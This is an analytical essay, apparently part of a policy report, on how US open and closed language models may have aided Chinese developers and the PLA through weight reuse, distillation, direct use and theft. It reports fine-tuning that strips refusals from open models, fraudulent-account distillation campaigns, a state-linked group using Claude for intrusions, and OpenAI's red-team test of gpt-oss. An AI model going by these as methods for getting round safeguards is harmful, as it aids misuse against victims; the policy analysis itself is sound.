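By these measures, the Chinese models are about as unrelated to Llama as Mistral's model is, apart from one odd result. DeepSeek's early 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.38 on HuReF, while no other unrelated pair scored above 0.09. Similar settings at the start of training might explain this, though that is a guess. Copying is an unlikely explanation, because the model's AWM score is near zero and real copies scored above 0.99 on both measures.

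Zhang and Goldstein compared 25 models, including versions of Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi. The only copying they list among these is between models from the same developer, such as the small Llama 3.2 models that Meta cut down from a larger one. They describe the origin of Huawei's Pangu Pro as unclear. Their method can detect copying between companies, since it correctly traced layers in a model called SOLAR to a Mistral model.

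These tests are incomplete. Chen and colleagues tested Yi-6B and a later Qwen, not the Yi-34B and the first Qwen that mattered in 2023. Weight tests also detect only inherited weights, so a new model distilled from an American one will pass as independent. Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, told the Senate there was strong evidence that Chinese companies distil American models, but distillation does not require open weights.

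### What a "Llama-style" architecture contains

A model's architecture specifies how its weights are used in calculations. Llama is a transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through dozens of layers. In each layer, an "attention" step adds information from earlier tokens to each token's list, and then a small network processes each list separately.

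EleutherAI, a non-profit group that builds open models, went through what Llama 2 had changed since the 2017 design:

| Change | Purpose | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-normalisation | Rescales the numbers before each step, which keeps training stable | Several groups, including Chinese academics working with Microsoft Research Asia |
| Rotary position embedding | Tells the model how far apart two tokens are | Zhuiyi Technology, a Chinese company, 2021 |
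| SwiGLU | Improves the small network in each layer | Google, 2020 |
| Grouped-query attention | Saves memory when the model is running | Google, 2023 |

Rotary embedding treats pairs of a token's numbers as points on a plane and rotates them by an angle proportional to the token's position. If the model rotates the token at position m by mθ and the one at position n by nθ, the angle between them changes by (m − n)θ, which depends only on how far apart they are. In the small network, SwiGLU computes D(σ(Gx) ⊙ Ux) for an input x, where G, U and D are weight matrices, σ is a fixed curve and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. This lets σ(Gx) control how much of Ux gets through.

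Grouped-query attention reduces the memory a model uses to store results from earlier text. Attention has many units, called heads, that detect different patterns. In the original design, each head stores its own results for every token. Yi-34B's 56 heads share 8 sets of results, so storing them takes a seventh of the memory.

Meta invented none of these four techniques, and one came from a Chinese company. EleutherAI slightly overstates how long they had been known, since grouped-query attention was only months old when Llama 2 came out. Meta did show that the combination worked in strong models of several sizes, which saved other developers some trial and error. This was already partly known, because Google had used SwiGLU and a method closely related to grouped-query attention in PaLM, whose weights it never released.

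### The Yi-34B episode

The best-known case of borrowing from Llama involved 01.AI, a company that the computer scientist Kai-Fu Lee founded in June 2023 and that released Yi-34B that November. A developer posting as ehartford on Hugging Face soon pointed out that Yi's architecture was exactly Llama's, except that 01.AI had renamed two tensors, which are blocks of weights. The post thanked 01.AI for an excellent model and asked it to restore the usual names so that Llama software would work with Yi. Richard Lin of 01.AI agreed and blamed an oversight, saying the team had renamed things during its training experiments and forgotten to change them back.

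The request turned into a scandal. One participant in the discussion reported widespread criticism in the Chinese media, where many believed that 01.AI had changed the names to get around Meta's licence. Llama 2's licence forbade using Llama to improve other language models, and some participants argued that the licence covered the architecture's code as well as the weights. A contributor to Hugging Face's own version of that code replied that Meta's licence did not apply to that version. Hartford, who had started the discussion, saw nothing wrong with the borrowing. The South China Morning Post's *Chinese tech unicorn 01.AI admits ‘oversight’ in changing name of AI model* quotes him as saying that open-source developers often share code and that "this is normal for us".

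01.AI's public answer was less candid than Lin's. TechNode (2023) reports that the company told Chinese outlets it had based Yi's design on the proven structure of GPT. This was true of practically every language model by then, and the company avoided the question about Llama. 01.AI's later technical report, *Yi*, says plainly that the code is based on LLaMA's implementation.

In February 2024 *The New York Times* went further, writing that 01.AI had built on Meta's technology, "training its system with new data to make it more powerful", which sounds as if the company had fine-tuned Llama. EleutherAI called this a misreading of the Hugging Face discussion. 01.AI says it trained Yi from scratch on 3.1 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text.

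If Llama helped 01.AI build Yi-34B, 01.AI still did most of the expensive work itself. The computation needed to train a model is roughly proportional to its parameters multiplied by its training tokens. 01.AI trained Yi-34B's 34 billion parameters on 3.1 trillion tokens, and Meta trained the 70 billion parameters of its largest Llama 2 model on about 2 trillion, so 01.AI did about 75% as much computation as Meta. A company that started from Llama's weights could have skipped nearly all of that computation.

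01.AI also had to collect and clean its own data, which EleutherAI considers the main reason models differ. Meta had said almost nothing about Llama 2's training data and had not released its training software. So the Yi episode is good evidence that a Chinese company copied Llama's architecture and was reluctant to admit it, but the architecture was the easiest part of Llama to reproduce.

### Methods and software

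Meta probably helped 01.AI more through its research papers than through Llama's architecture. To train Yi, 01.AI filtered web pages with CCNet, a method Facebook researchers had published in 2019. It fine-tuned the chat version on fewer than 10,000 carefully written examples, an approach it credits partly to LIMA, a 2023 study by Meta and university researchers. It also slowed the rotation in Yi's rotary embedding, as another Meta team had suggested, so that the model could read up to 200,000 tokens at once.

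Meta could have published all three methods without releasing any weights, and CCNet came out more than three years before LLaMA. A ban on releasing weights would therefore not have prevented most of this help. LIMA is a partial exception, because its university authors needed access to LLaMA to do the experiment. Other outsiders, including the makers of Vicuna, also learned a great deal about fine-tuning by working on Llama. Chinese developers benefited from these lessons, which would have been fewer or come later if no good model had been available to experiment on.

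Shared software is the benefit that depends most on the release. Thousands of developers wrote programs to run, compress and fine-tune Llama, and any model with the same architecture and names could use them. The original request to 01.AI was meant to make Yi compatible with these programs. One participant had already got Yi working in a popular program with what looked like a simple renaming, and another predicted that the change would bring Yi "more tunes and wider adoption". 01.AI has thanked the Llama community for reducing the work of building a model from scratch. But much of 01.AI's training software came from elsewhere, including Nvidia's Megatron and Microsoft's DeepSpeed.

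The shared software may also have made Chinese models easier for the PLA to adopt. A laboratory that had set up its programs for Llama could switch to Yi with very little work. This is a form of indirect uplift, but it also made PLA-linked teams less dependent on Meta, since they could replace Llama as soon as a better Chinese model appeared.

### DeepSeek and influence in the other direction

DeepSeek's first language models, from late 2023, largely followed Llama's design, but the company had moved away from it by the middle of 2024. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, explained why in a July 2024 interview, translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*. The interviewer remarked that most Chinese companies copied Llama's architecture. Liang thought this was reasonable for a company that wanted to launch products quickly, but he estimated that Llama's structure was two generations behind the international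 frontier in training efficiency and running costs. DeepSeek needed a better design because it wanted to build artificial general intelligence with limited computing power.

Liang had an interest in presenting DeepSeek as an innovator among imitators. But if the estimate was even roughly right, Llama gave Chinese companies a design that was already behind those of the leading closed laboratories. That design could help a newcomer get started, but it would not have helped a company catch up with those laboratories.

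DeepSeek's V2 model of May 2024 introduced a new form of attention that cut memory use to between 5% and 13% of the original design's. The improvement over Llama-style models with grouped-query attention was smaller, since one such model, Yi-34B, had already cut memory use to about 14%. It was still an original advance, and Americans noticed it. ChinaTalk reports that Andrew Carr, a former OpenAI employee, applied the V2 paper's training setup to his own models. That is only one example, and the leading closed laboratories disclose too little about their designs for outsiders to know how much they borrowed. A clearer case is the rotary embedding, which a Chinese company invented and Meta built into Llama itself.

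Weights have also moved in both directions. Zhang and Goldstein mention a case in which testers linked Llama3-V, an American student project, to the Chinese model MiniCPM. The testers asked it about rare inscriptions on ancient oracle bones, because unrelated models are unlikely to give the same answers on that subject by chance.

DeepSeek's work on its reasoning model R1 shows both kinds of influence. R1 was built on DeepSeek's own V3, but DeepSeek also released six smaller models based on other companies' weights. DeepInfra's *DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B*, a hosting company's copy of the model's documentation, lists four based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and two on Meta's Llama 3.1 and 3.3. DeepSeek fine-tuned all six on 800,000 samples it had prepared with R1, so the two Llama-based models combined general ability from Meta's weights with reasoning learned from a Chinese model.

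Americans could use all of this as well. DeepSeek's licence for R1 allowed anyone to distil it into other models, whereas Llama 2's licence had prohibited this. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature*, explained the training method. An American company could therefore download a Llama model that a Chinese company had improved, or apply the method to its own model.

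The Llama version is also the most concrete link between Meta's weights and the PLA's use of Chinese models. The "DeepSeek-70B" that a PLA laboratory wanted to run in May 2025 was probably the one based on Llama 3.3, which Meta had released the previous December. If so, Meta's weights had gone into a Chinese product and then into a PLA purchasing request within six months. Even in this case, the uplift from Llama was probably small, because DeepSeek offered a 32-billion-parameter version based on Alibaba's Qwen at the same time and could have used Alibaba's 72-billion-parameter model if Llama had not existed.

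Meta's use of a Chinese invention does not change how much time Llama saved 01.AI. The advances that DeepSeek published in 2024 and 2025 show that the company no longer needed Llama's design by then, but they do not show that it could have done equally well without that design in 2023.

### How much time did Llama save?

No published study estimates how good the Chinese models would have been without Llama, or when they would have come out. The closest figures are from Liang, who estimated that China's best developers needed about four times as much computing power as the world's best. They needed twice as much because of weaker model structures and training, and twice again because they used data less efficiently. But this estimate compares Chinese developers with the world's best and doesn't isolate Llama's effect.

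Llama's weights saved no training time for Chinese companies that trained their models from scratch. At a rough guess, the architecture probably saved them some weeks of experiments, and perhaps a month or two for a new company. 01.AI released Yi-34B about five months after the company was founded, which would have been harder without a proven design. But its engineers say they still did extensive architecture experiments, and Zhipu and Tsinghua University had trained GLM-130B before LLaMA existed. The shared software may have saved many developers a few days each. That adds up to a lot of work, but it probably did not bring the leading models out much sooner.

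A delay of this size would increase the earlier estimate of the PLA's head start without overturning it. ChatGLM2 came out about four months after LLaMA. If Zhipu had needed two more months without Llama, the PLA would have waited six months for a comparable small model. Llama's release would then have saved the PLA four months directly and two more by speeding up Zhipu's work. The two months are an assumption, and the true figure could be zero because Zhipu already had experience with large models.

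A laboratory could measure part of the effect by training two models on the same data, one with Llama's architecture and the other with the best design published before February 2023, and then measuring how much more computation the older design needed to reach the same quality. Chinese companies' records from 2023 would be more useful, because they would show which experiments engineers skipped after seeing Llama.

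## Would closed models have kept the capability from the PLA?

If Meta had kept Llama's weights private and only sold access to the model, as OpenAI did with GPT-3.5, a PLA-linked team could still have used Llama through an account, trained its own model on Llama's answers, or tried to steal the weights. People who argue that closed models leak too are referring to all three routes. Chinese military researchers have used closed American models and trained on their answers, though they seem to have gained less from this than the headlines suggest. There seems to be no public evidence that China has stolen the weights of a leading American model.

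### How distillation works

Two computer scientists at the University of Notre Dame provide a harmless example. Programmers like to have a one-sentence description of what each piece of code does. In 2023 GPT-3.5 wrote good ones, but many organisations refuse to send their code to an outside company. Su and McMillan (2023), in *Distilled GPT for Source Code Summarization*, trained a small model to do the same job on a local machine:

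1. They took about 2.15 million short pieces of code, called methods, from public projects in the programming language Java.
2. They sent each one to GPT-3.5, asked for a one-sentence description, and threw away replies that were empty or not in English.
3. They fine-tuned a small open model called jam, which had already learned Java, on the pairs of code and description.
4. They showed programmers descriptions from both models, without naming the models, and asked which was better.

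In the third step, the student model sees the code x and has to predict the teacher's description one token at a time. Training adjusts the student's weights to make this sum as small as possible:

−Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here yₜ is the teacher's next token, and p is the probability that the student assigns to it. A token adds 0.69 to the sum if p is 0.5, but only 0.11 if p is 0.9. Ordinary fine-tuning applies the same formula to human writing. A developer who also had the teacher's weights could learn more by using them to calculate the teacher's probability for every possible next token, which is more informative than the chosen token alone.

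Jam performed very well for a model with only 350 million parameters. Its final training took ten and a half hours on a single workstation card. Over 450 comparisons, programmers preferred GPT-3.5's description 52% of the time and jam's 46% of the time. Su and McMillan found no statistically significant difference in accuracy, completeness or concision. The full set of queries would have cost around $700 at OpenAI's price at the time of about $2 per million tokens, if we guess that each request and its answer came to 170 tokens.

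GPT-3.5's descriptions of code were also better training data than people's. Su and McMillan trained one copy of jam on 170,000 descriptions by the code's programmers, and another on GPT-3.5's descriptions of the same code. Readers preferred the second copy's descriptions 71% of the time and the first copy's 24%.

### What the student does and does not inherit

A student model learns to behave like its teacher on inputs similar to its training examples. Jam learned to describe Java code, but not to translate a news report or plan a supply route, which GPT-3.5 could attempt. Su and McMillan cite earlier research which found that small models trained to imitate everything ChatGPT does tend to fail on requests unlike their examples. The student can also make mistakes of its own. One copy of jam wrote that a program raises an error "if the requested time is not found", but the program actually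 raises it if the requested time has already passed.

A distilled model may not inherit its teacher model's safeguards, because its developer chooses which examples it is trained on. Anthropic raised this concern in its reply to Reuters in July 2026. But safeguards against military questions were never much of an obstacle for anyone with an open model, since Scale AI removed Llama 3's refusals by fine-tuning.

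In distillation, the quality of the student model matters as much as that of the teacher. Su and McMillan also trained StarCoder, an open model more than forty times the size of jam. StarCoder took longer to train, but after 170,000 examples from GPT-3.5 it matched that model's wording as closely as jam did after 2.15 million. This is only one experiment, scored mainly on wording, but it suggests that open releases make closed models easier to distil by providing better students. LMSYS had already combined an open student with a closed teacher in 2023, when it made Vicuna by fine-tuning the first LLaMA on conversations with ChatGPT.

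Larger student models can also learn more general skills. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters story based on more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a November 2024 paper from Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's reasoning model o1 and had another OpenAI model translate them, which gave them 10,750 examples in two languages. They then used these examples to further train Alibaba's 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation is attractive because a team can save the answer to an expensive query and train on it repeatedly. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying too much on distillation would leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

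A team can distil a few thousand answers into a Qwen model only because Qwen already has most of the ability. Similarly, the jam model in Su and McMillan's example had been trained on 52 million Java methods before it was trained on any of GPT-3.5's answers. Using distillation to add a skill to a capable model takes far fewer resources than using it to build a capable model from nothing.

### What the military papers contain

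The July 2026 Reuters story by Baptista is the main evidence that the PLA itself has benefited. Most of the papers behind it came from Cheung, whose own analysis for the Jamestown Foundation appeared a day earlier, and Reuters added about two dozen cases. The version in Aaj News' *Chinese military used US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) describes "widespread use" of distillation by PLA-linked researchers. But distillation is also the ordinary way to shrink a model that one already owns, and some of the cases seem to be of that kind:

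| Researchers | Teacher | What the student does | Reported American teacher? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLA Unit 96941 | GPT-3.5 | Summarises code | Yes |
| North University of China | Claude 3 Haiku | Sorts text, for monitoring social media | Yes |
| Xidian University and a People's Armed Police laboratory | OpenAI's InstructGPT | Reasons step by step | Yes |
| NUDT | An image-processing model | Helps drones navigate and target | No |
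| AMS | A target-recognition model | Runs on tactical hardware in simulated naval operations | No |
| A smart-city institute of the state electronics group CETC | Models for security cameras | Identifies faces in crowds | No |

There are no reports that the projects closest to combat trained their models on the output of American ones. A drone that loses its radio link needs a model small enough to run on board, and NUDT's researchers used distillation to make one. That could be a serious military gain, but they could have achieved it even if every American model had been closed, or if OpenAI and Anthropic had never existed. Reuters did not publish how many of the 80 papers and patents used a closed American model, so the total is little evidence of how much capability leaked from closed models.

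PLA researchers also see distillation as a threat to their own models. In January 2026, researchers at the Army Engineering University published a paper that describes how an outsider might copy a model without access to its parameters and proposes defences. The PLA wants to protect its models from distillation, so it evidently sees some value in restricting access to them.

### The GPT-3.5 study

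In the case that got the most attention, researchers in Unit 96941 used sample output from GPT-3.5 to train an open-source model that can run locally. You, Liu and colleagues (2025) explain in the abstract of *Code summarization based on large model knowledge distillation* that they did this because many organisations cannot accept sending code to an outside company. Aaj News reported that the unit used GPT-3.5 to process "sensitive military source code", but sending secret code to OpenAI would have defeated the purpose. GPT-3.5 probably described code that was not secret, and the unit wanted the local model for its secret code.

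The abstract also follows Su and McMillan's almost sentence by sentence. Both define a code summary, note that ChatGPT writes them well, raise the problem of sending code to third parties, and present an open model trained on GPT-3.5's output as an alternative. Both student models have 350 million parameters. Cheung quotes the Chinese paper as finding no significant differences between student and teacher in accuracy, completeness or concision. Su and McMillan had found the same two years earlier.

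The unit appears to have replicated the Notre Dame study and may have reused its materials. Su and McMillan had published their code and GPT-3.5's answers so that others could check their work, so the unit could have trained its model without sending any requests to OpenAI. This is an inference from the resemblance between the studies, and You and colleagues do not say in their abstract where their GPT-3.5 output came from. If it is right, the best-known case of a closed model leaking to the PLA resulted largely from American academics publishing a dataset, and OpenAI would have had no requests from the unit to detect.

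It is unclear what kind of unit this was. Reuters calls it a military intelligence and cyber-warfare unit in Beijing, and SiliconANGLE (2026) goes further, calling it the PLA's "main cyberwarfare group". Cheung thinks it may belong to the Rocket Force, which runs China's land-based missiles, because the PLA gives that force all the unit numbers that begin with 96. You et al. give only the number and a Beijing postcode. The Rocket Force is the better guess because Cheung gives a reason for it, but the number isn't enough to tell what the unit does.

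A tool that describes code could help military programmers maintain old software. But by the time the paper came out in 2025, the PLA could run DeepSeek's much stronger models on its own machines, so the counterfactual uplift was probably close to zero. It may have been larger when the researchers did the work.

### The Claude classifier and the limits of the evidence

Researchers at the North University of China, which has close links to the weapons industry, used Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku to write training examples for a text classifier, which they proposed using to monitor social media and moderate content. Anthropic told Reuters that it does not offer Claude commercially in China, but this restriction did not keep every Chinese researcher from using it. The classifier matters more for censorship than for war, and the researchers could have had a Chinese model write the examples or paid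 students to do it.

Three footnotes in Cheung's article seem to have changed places, so the one for this study leads to the wrong paper. The note for the Claude classifier cites a paper on attacks against image-reading models in military command systems. A note for a claim about watermarks cites a paper on sorting text with little data and weak hardware, which is probably the Claude study. The slip looks clerical, and Reuters says it verified the academic literature. More troublingly, Cheung presents another paper as work on concealing the distillation of a model, but its title suggests it is about tampering with a model that several parties train together. Someone should check every paper in the collection to see which really involve copying an American model.

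Cheung is also inconsistent about how much distillation matters. In the article's opening summary it is "essential" to the rise of Chinese AI, but in the conclusion its role "is not decisive". The second judgement fits the military cases better.

All three American teacher models were old or small. OpenAI announced InstructGPT in January 2022, GPT-3.5 followed later that year, and Claude 3 Haiku was the smallest of the models Anthropic released in March 2024. Publication delays of one to two years partly explain this. PLA researchers may well be distilling much better models now, but because of those delays, the published cases cannot show it. They document small gains in narrow tasks from models that Chinese developers have since overtaken.

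### The accusations against Chinese companies

If closed models have helped the PLA substantially, the help probably came through Chinese companies. A company with thousands of accounts can collect far more answers from a closed model than a military laboratory can, and the PLA can then download or buy the company's model. McFaul and Bresnick point out that DeepSeek and other leading Chinese laboratories reportedly distilled American models, so distillation is another way American technology can reach the PLA.

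Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic accused Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, early in the year. Anthropic's first complaint covered 16 million exchanges with Claude through more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Just Security. A second, in June, was about Alibaba. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a Washington think tank, collected the figures in its October 2026 report, *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*. Anthropic attributed at least 28.8 million exchanges to Alibaba-affiliated operators, 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. SCSP stresses that these are a provider's allegations, which nobody has independently verified.

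The figure for DeepSeek, 150,000 answers, is surprisingly small for the company that the PLA's buyers like best. DeepSeek used 800,000 samples from its own R1 just to fine-tune the six small models it released alongside R1. A well-chosen set of 150,000 answers could still teach a model skills such as using tools or laying out a long piece of reasoning. DeepSeek may also have collected many more answers from other American models.

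The US government joined in with an April memo from Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, and a more detailed document in September, which the NSA published jointly with the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) lists the six as DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (formerly Zhipu, the developer of ChatGLM). The agencies described distillation as the core of how these companies build models. By their account, Z.AI had collected billions of tokens of output from two leading American models, Claude Opus and GPT-5.5, by mid-2026. They were more cautious about Beijing's role, and wrote only that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness".

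Chinese officials denied the accusations and defended distillation. The embassy in Washington called the April memo "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. After the September advisory, a foreign ministry spokesperson urged the United States to stop making unfounded accusations and credited China's progress to self-reliance, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). The commerce ministry said that developers everywhere, including American ones, distil models, according to Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026) in the state-run *Global Times*. Moonshot denied having built its Kimi K3 by distillation and pointed to its own innovations. Chinese officials were a little more accommodating in private. A US official told Reuters that, at talks in Chengdu in July, they said they were open to acting against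 intellectual-property theft but promised nothing specific.

Companies are accused of using fraudulent accounts to collect answers on a huge scale, against the provider's terms. The commerce ministry is right that distillation is common and that a neutral technique should not count as an attack. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has noted the irony of the complaints, given that Anthropic trained its own models on internet data without asking permission, but neither point answers the accusation. The evidence for some unauthorised collection is fairly strong, since several American companies and three agencies have described it in detail, but its importance to the finished models is much less certain.

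### How much distillation explains

Chinese models sometimes misidentify themselves or their maker, which is often taken as evidence that they were distilled from closed models. Cheung cites a study led by the Chinese Academy of Sciences in which Alibaba's Qwen-Max called itself Claude and DeepSeek's V3 said that OpenAI had created it. These answers are suggestive, but a model can also pick up the names from ordinary training data, which includes text from the internet written by ChatGPT and Claude. Nobody supposes that the US Army secretly distilled GPT-4, yet its TRACLM-v3 also named OpenAI as its creator.

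Trends in capability do not settle the question either. SCSP uses an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines more than 50 benchmarks. On that index, the best Chinese models trailed the best American ones by roughly 26 points in September 2023, 3 in January 2025 and 9 in November 2025. The agencies say the campaigns had begun by late 2024, so the gap was narrowest within weeks of the first campaigns they describe and widened while the campaigns continued. This timing fits poorly with a US official's claim to Reuters that distillation was the main reason Chinese models had caught up. However, the campaigns may have begun earlier than the agencies know, and the gap might have widened further without them. SCSP cautions that convergence does not establish causation, and two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that engineering, algorithms, data and model design also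 mattered.

EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that Anthropic has now attributed distillation campaigns to seven China-based laboratories, but that the disclosures do not measure how much distillation has contributed to Chinese AI as a whole. A company could measure its effect by training the same base model with and without the American models' answers. Chinese companies have presumably done something like this, but they have no reason to publish the results.

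The effect of distillation on Chinese models is unknown. Even if training on American models' answers made DeepSeek's models considerably better, the military gain would depend on whether they improved at something the PLA uses them for. Better computer code would probably help a cyber unit, but a better English style would not help an officer who wants a Chinese summary of a Chinese report.

### Using a closed model directly

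A state can also use a closed model without copying it. The contractor DataExa used ChatGPT to run the chatbot in its military demonstration. Anthropic reported a more serious case in November 2025. It said with high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude for espionage against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group broke into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude had done 80–90% of the work.

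The company closed the accounts, notified the organisations affected and worked with the authorities. It did not publicly link the group to the PLA. The only detailed description of what happened comes from the company itself, which sells AI for cyber defence and so has some interest in showing how capable its models are.

This case is stronger evidence that closed models leak than any of the distillation papers. The group used a leading model at full strength, without having to train a student model, and its attacks on some targets succeeded before Anthropic stopped them. But Anthropic could detect the campaign, end it and warn the victims only because it held the weights. If the group had run a downloaded model of the same quality on its own computers, the victims would have had to discover the intrusions themselves.

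### Leaks and stolen weights

Someone who obtains a model's weights gets all of its capabilities, including any that distillation would miss because nobody prompted the model for them. The 2023 leak of the first LLaMA is the clearest case of a company losing control of a major model's weights. But Meta had already shared those weights with outside researchers, so the leak is little evidence of how secure weights are when a company keeps them on its own servers.

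AI trade secrets have been stolen for China's benefit. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Ding had copied thousands of pages of confidential documents while developing ties to Chinese technology companies. The documents described Google's AI chips and the software that links thousands of them into a supercomputer. This information could help China train models, but Ding was not charged with stealing a model's weights.

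Outsiders have also broken into AI companies. *The New York Times* reported in 2024 that a hacker had got into OpenAI's internal messages in early 2023 and taken details of its technology. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models, and OpenAI's executives believed the hacker was a private individual with no known link to a foreign government.

No company or court appears to have publicly documented a Chinese theft of a frontier model's weights. This is weak evidence that none has happened, because a competent intelligence service would try to leave no trace and a company that discovered a theft might keep quiet about it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND study by Nevo and colleagues, identified 38 kinds of attack and concluded that protecting weights against the most capable states would need much more investment. Theft is therefore a plausible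 way for the PLA to obtain closed models in the future, but there is no public evidence that it has already made keeping models closed pointless.

Tests for copied weights could provide some evidence of theft. If a Chinese company had released a model built from stolen GPT or Claude weights, the original developer could compare the two and would probably recognise its own work. No American company has announced such a match. But the tests would not find a stolen model that the PLA kept on its own networks.

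### The four routes compared

The routes differ so much that it is misleading to group three of them together as "leaks":

| Route | What the PLA gets | Cost to the PLA | Delay | Can the developer notice? | Can the developer undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open release | All the weights | Hardware and staff | None | No | No |
| Hosted access | Use of the whole model, but only online | Fees | None | Often | It can end further use |
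| Distillation | Selected skills, in a model the PLA controls | Fees, a base model and training | Weeks to months | Sometimes | It can stop collection but cannot recall the student |
| Theft | All the weights | An espionage operation | Unpredictable, possibly none | Perhaps, and perhaps too late | No |

Hosted access is the least useful of these for secret work, because every request goes to an American company's computers. Distillation solves that problem for a particular task, which is presumably why PLA researchers like it.

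Distillation can be quick. Su and McMillan collected their answers in a month and trained jam in less than a day. SCSP repeats a report that MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. A large company still has to select the answers, train on them and test the result, and the PLA then has to adopt the finished model. AFCEA's *CISA Warns AI Companies of Malicious Knowledge Distillation Campaigns* summarises the official view that distillation gives Chinese companies restricted capabilities in less time and at lower cost than developing them independently. But distillation is slower and more expensive than downloading the original model, and it produces a worse one.

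Providers have some power to interfere with distillation, but it is limited. In *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, Uren (2026) doubted that the government's plans would frighten Chinese laboratories. The September advisory suggested that providers quietly give altered answers to suspected distillers. The Next Web objected that customers wrongly suspected would get worse answers and have no way of knowing. Companies also want to sell answers to as many people as possible, so they will never block everything that looks suspicious.

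### Whether imperfect closure is worth anything

The value of closure depends on how good the leaked version is and how soon it arrives. In another example with invented numbers, the PLA's analysts write 1,000 reports a month, each of which takes 60 minutes unaided and 40 with a fine-tuned Llama. If Meta keeps Llama closed, the PLA gets a distilled copy after four months, and a report then takes 45 minutes. Leaving Chinese models aside, the results over a year would be:

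| Policy | Months 1–4 | Months 5–12 | Hours saved in the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open release | 20 minutes saved per report | 20 minutes saved per report | 4,000 |
| Closed, and the PLA distils | Nothing saved | 15 minutes saved per report | 2,000 |
| Closed, and nothing leaks | Nothing saved | Nothing saved | 0 |

Keeping models closed would deny the PLA half of the benefit if their capabilities leaked through distilled copies. It would deny none of the benefit if the copies were perfect and immediate, and all of it if nobody had distilled the skill that the task required. Closure would be useless only if leaked versions were about as good, as early and as broad as the originals, and none of the published military cases comes close to showing that. Jam matched its teacher on one narrow task, but even for that task the Chinese version appeared two years after Notre Dame's.

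Distillation is a better objection to closing Llama in particular. Two of ChatBIT's makers had helped evaluate ChatGPT in 2023, so they could evidently get answers from it. They could have had it write military questions and answers based on public texts, then used these to fine-tune ChatGLM2, which was available from June of that year. The resulting chatbot would probably have answered basic questions about military affairs at least as well as ChatBIT. Closing Llama would therefore have denied the team very little, mainly because it could have used a capable Chinese model instead, and partly because ChatGPT could have supplied the training data.

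The same reasoning does not apply to a model far ahead of anything in China. If that model were closed, Chinese developers could distill only the skills they knew to ask for. They would need a strong student model and many of the closed model's answers, and they would have to query the provider again for each new skill. An open release would give them every skill at once, including those nobody had yet discovered, and a better student model for distilling the next closed model.

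A company can also restrict a model more tightly than OpenAI restricted GPT-3.5, by selling access only to customers whose identity it has checked or by keeping the model for its own staff. Distillation gets harder with fewer users, and it stops if outsiders never see the model's answers, which leaves theft as the main risk. But the company then gives up most of the sales that would pay for the model, and ordinary users lose a tool they would have used harmlessly.

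## When would an American open release give the PLA something new?

ChatBIT's makers could have used a Chinese model instead of Llama. In general, an American release gives the PLA something new only if it does some task better than any other model the PLA could get and the PLA has the hardware to run it. A developer can partly test for this before publishing the weights. OpenAI tried to in 2025 with gpt-oss, the family of open models that EdgeRunner AI later adapted for soldiers.

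### OpenAI's worst-case test

Developers had usually judged an open model's risk by how often it refused unsafe requests, which is a poor guide because anyone who downloads the weights can train the refusals away. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) therefore took the role of an attacker with skilled staff and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch.

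They started with the larger gpt-oss model, which has about 120 billion parameters, and used reinforcement learning to reward it for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model did no worse on a general science test. They then made two specialised versions. For biology, they trained the model to search the web as it reasoned and gave it practice questions, including laboratory protocols into which another OpenAI model had inserted errors. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, puzzles in which the solver must break into a program or decode a file to find a hidden string. The final test used professional-level challenges held back from training and five simulated networks.

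The comparison models were OpenAI's closed o3 and three Chinese open models, DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking:

| Test | Tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Tuned gpt-oss against Chinese open models |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, four main tests | One point better on one, worse on three | Clearly better on one, about level or slightly better on the others |
| Biology, four tests by the non-profit SecureBio | About the same on average | 3–5 points better than R1-0528 |
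| Professional hacking challenges | Worse | No comparison |
| Simulated networks | Both at 0% without hints | No comparison |

Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss would add at most a little to what open models could do in biology. The results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model, so the company had an interest in them. But the comparison probably overstated what gpt-oss adds in biology, because the researchers gave it extra training and did not do the same for the Chinese models, which an attacker could also have improved.

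Because the study compares gpt-oss with Chinese models, it measures counterfactual uplift rather than only gross benefit. In cybersecurity, however, the only baseline was o3, which outsiders could use only through OpenAI's service. The cybersecurity results therefore show that gpt-oss was no better at hacking than a model OpenAI already sold, but not whether it was better than the models a PLA unit could run privately.

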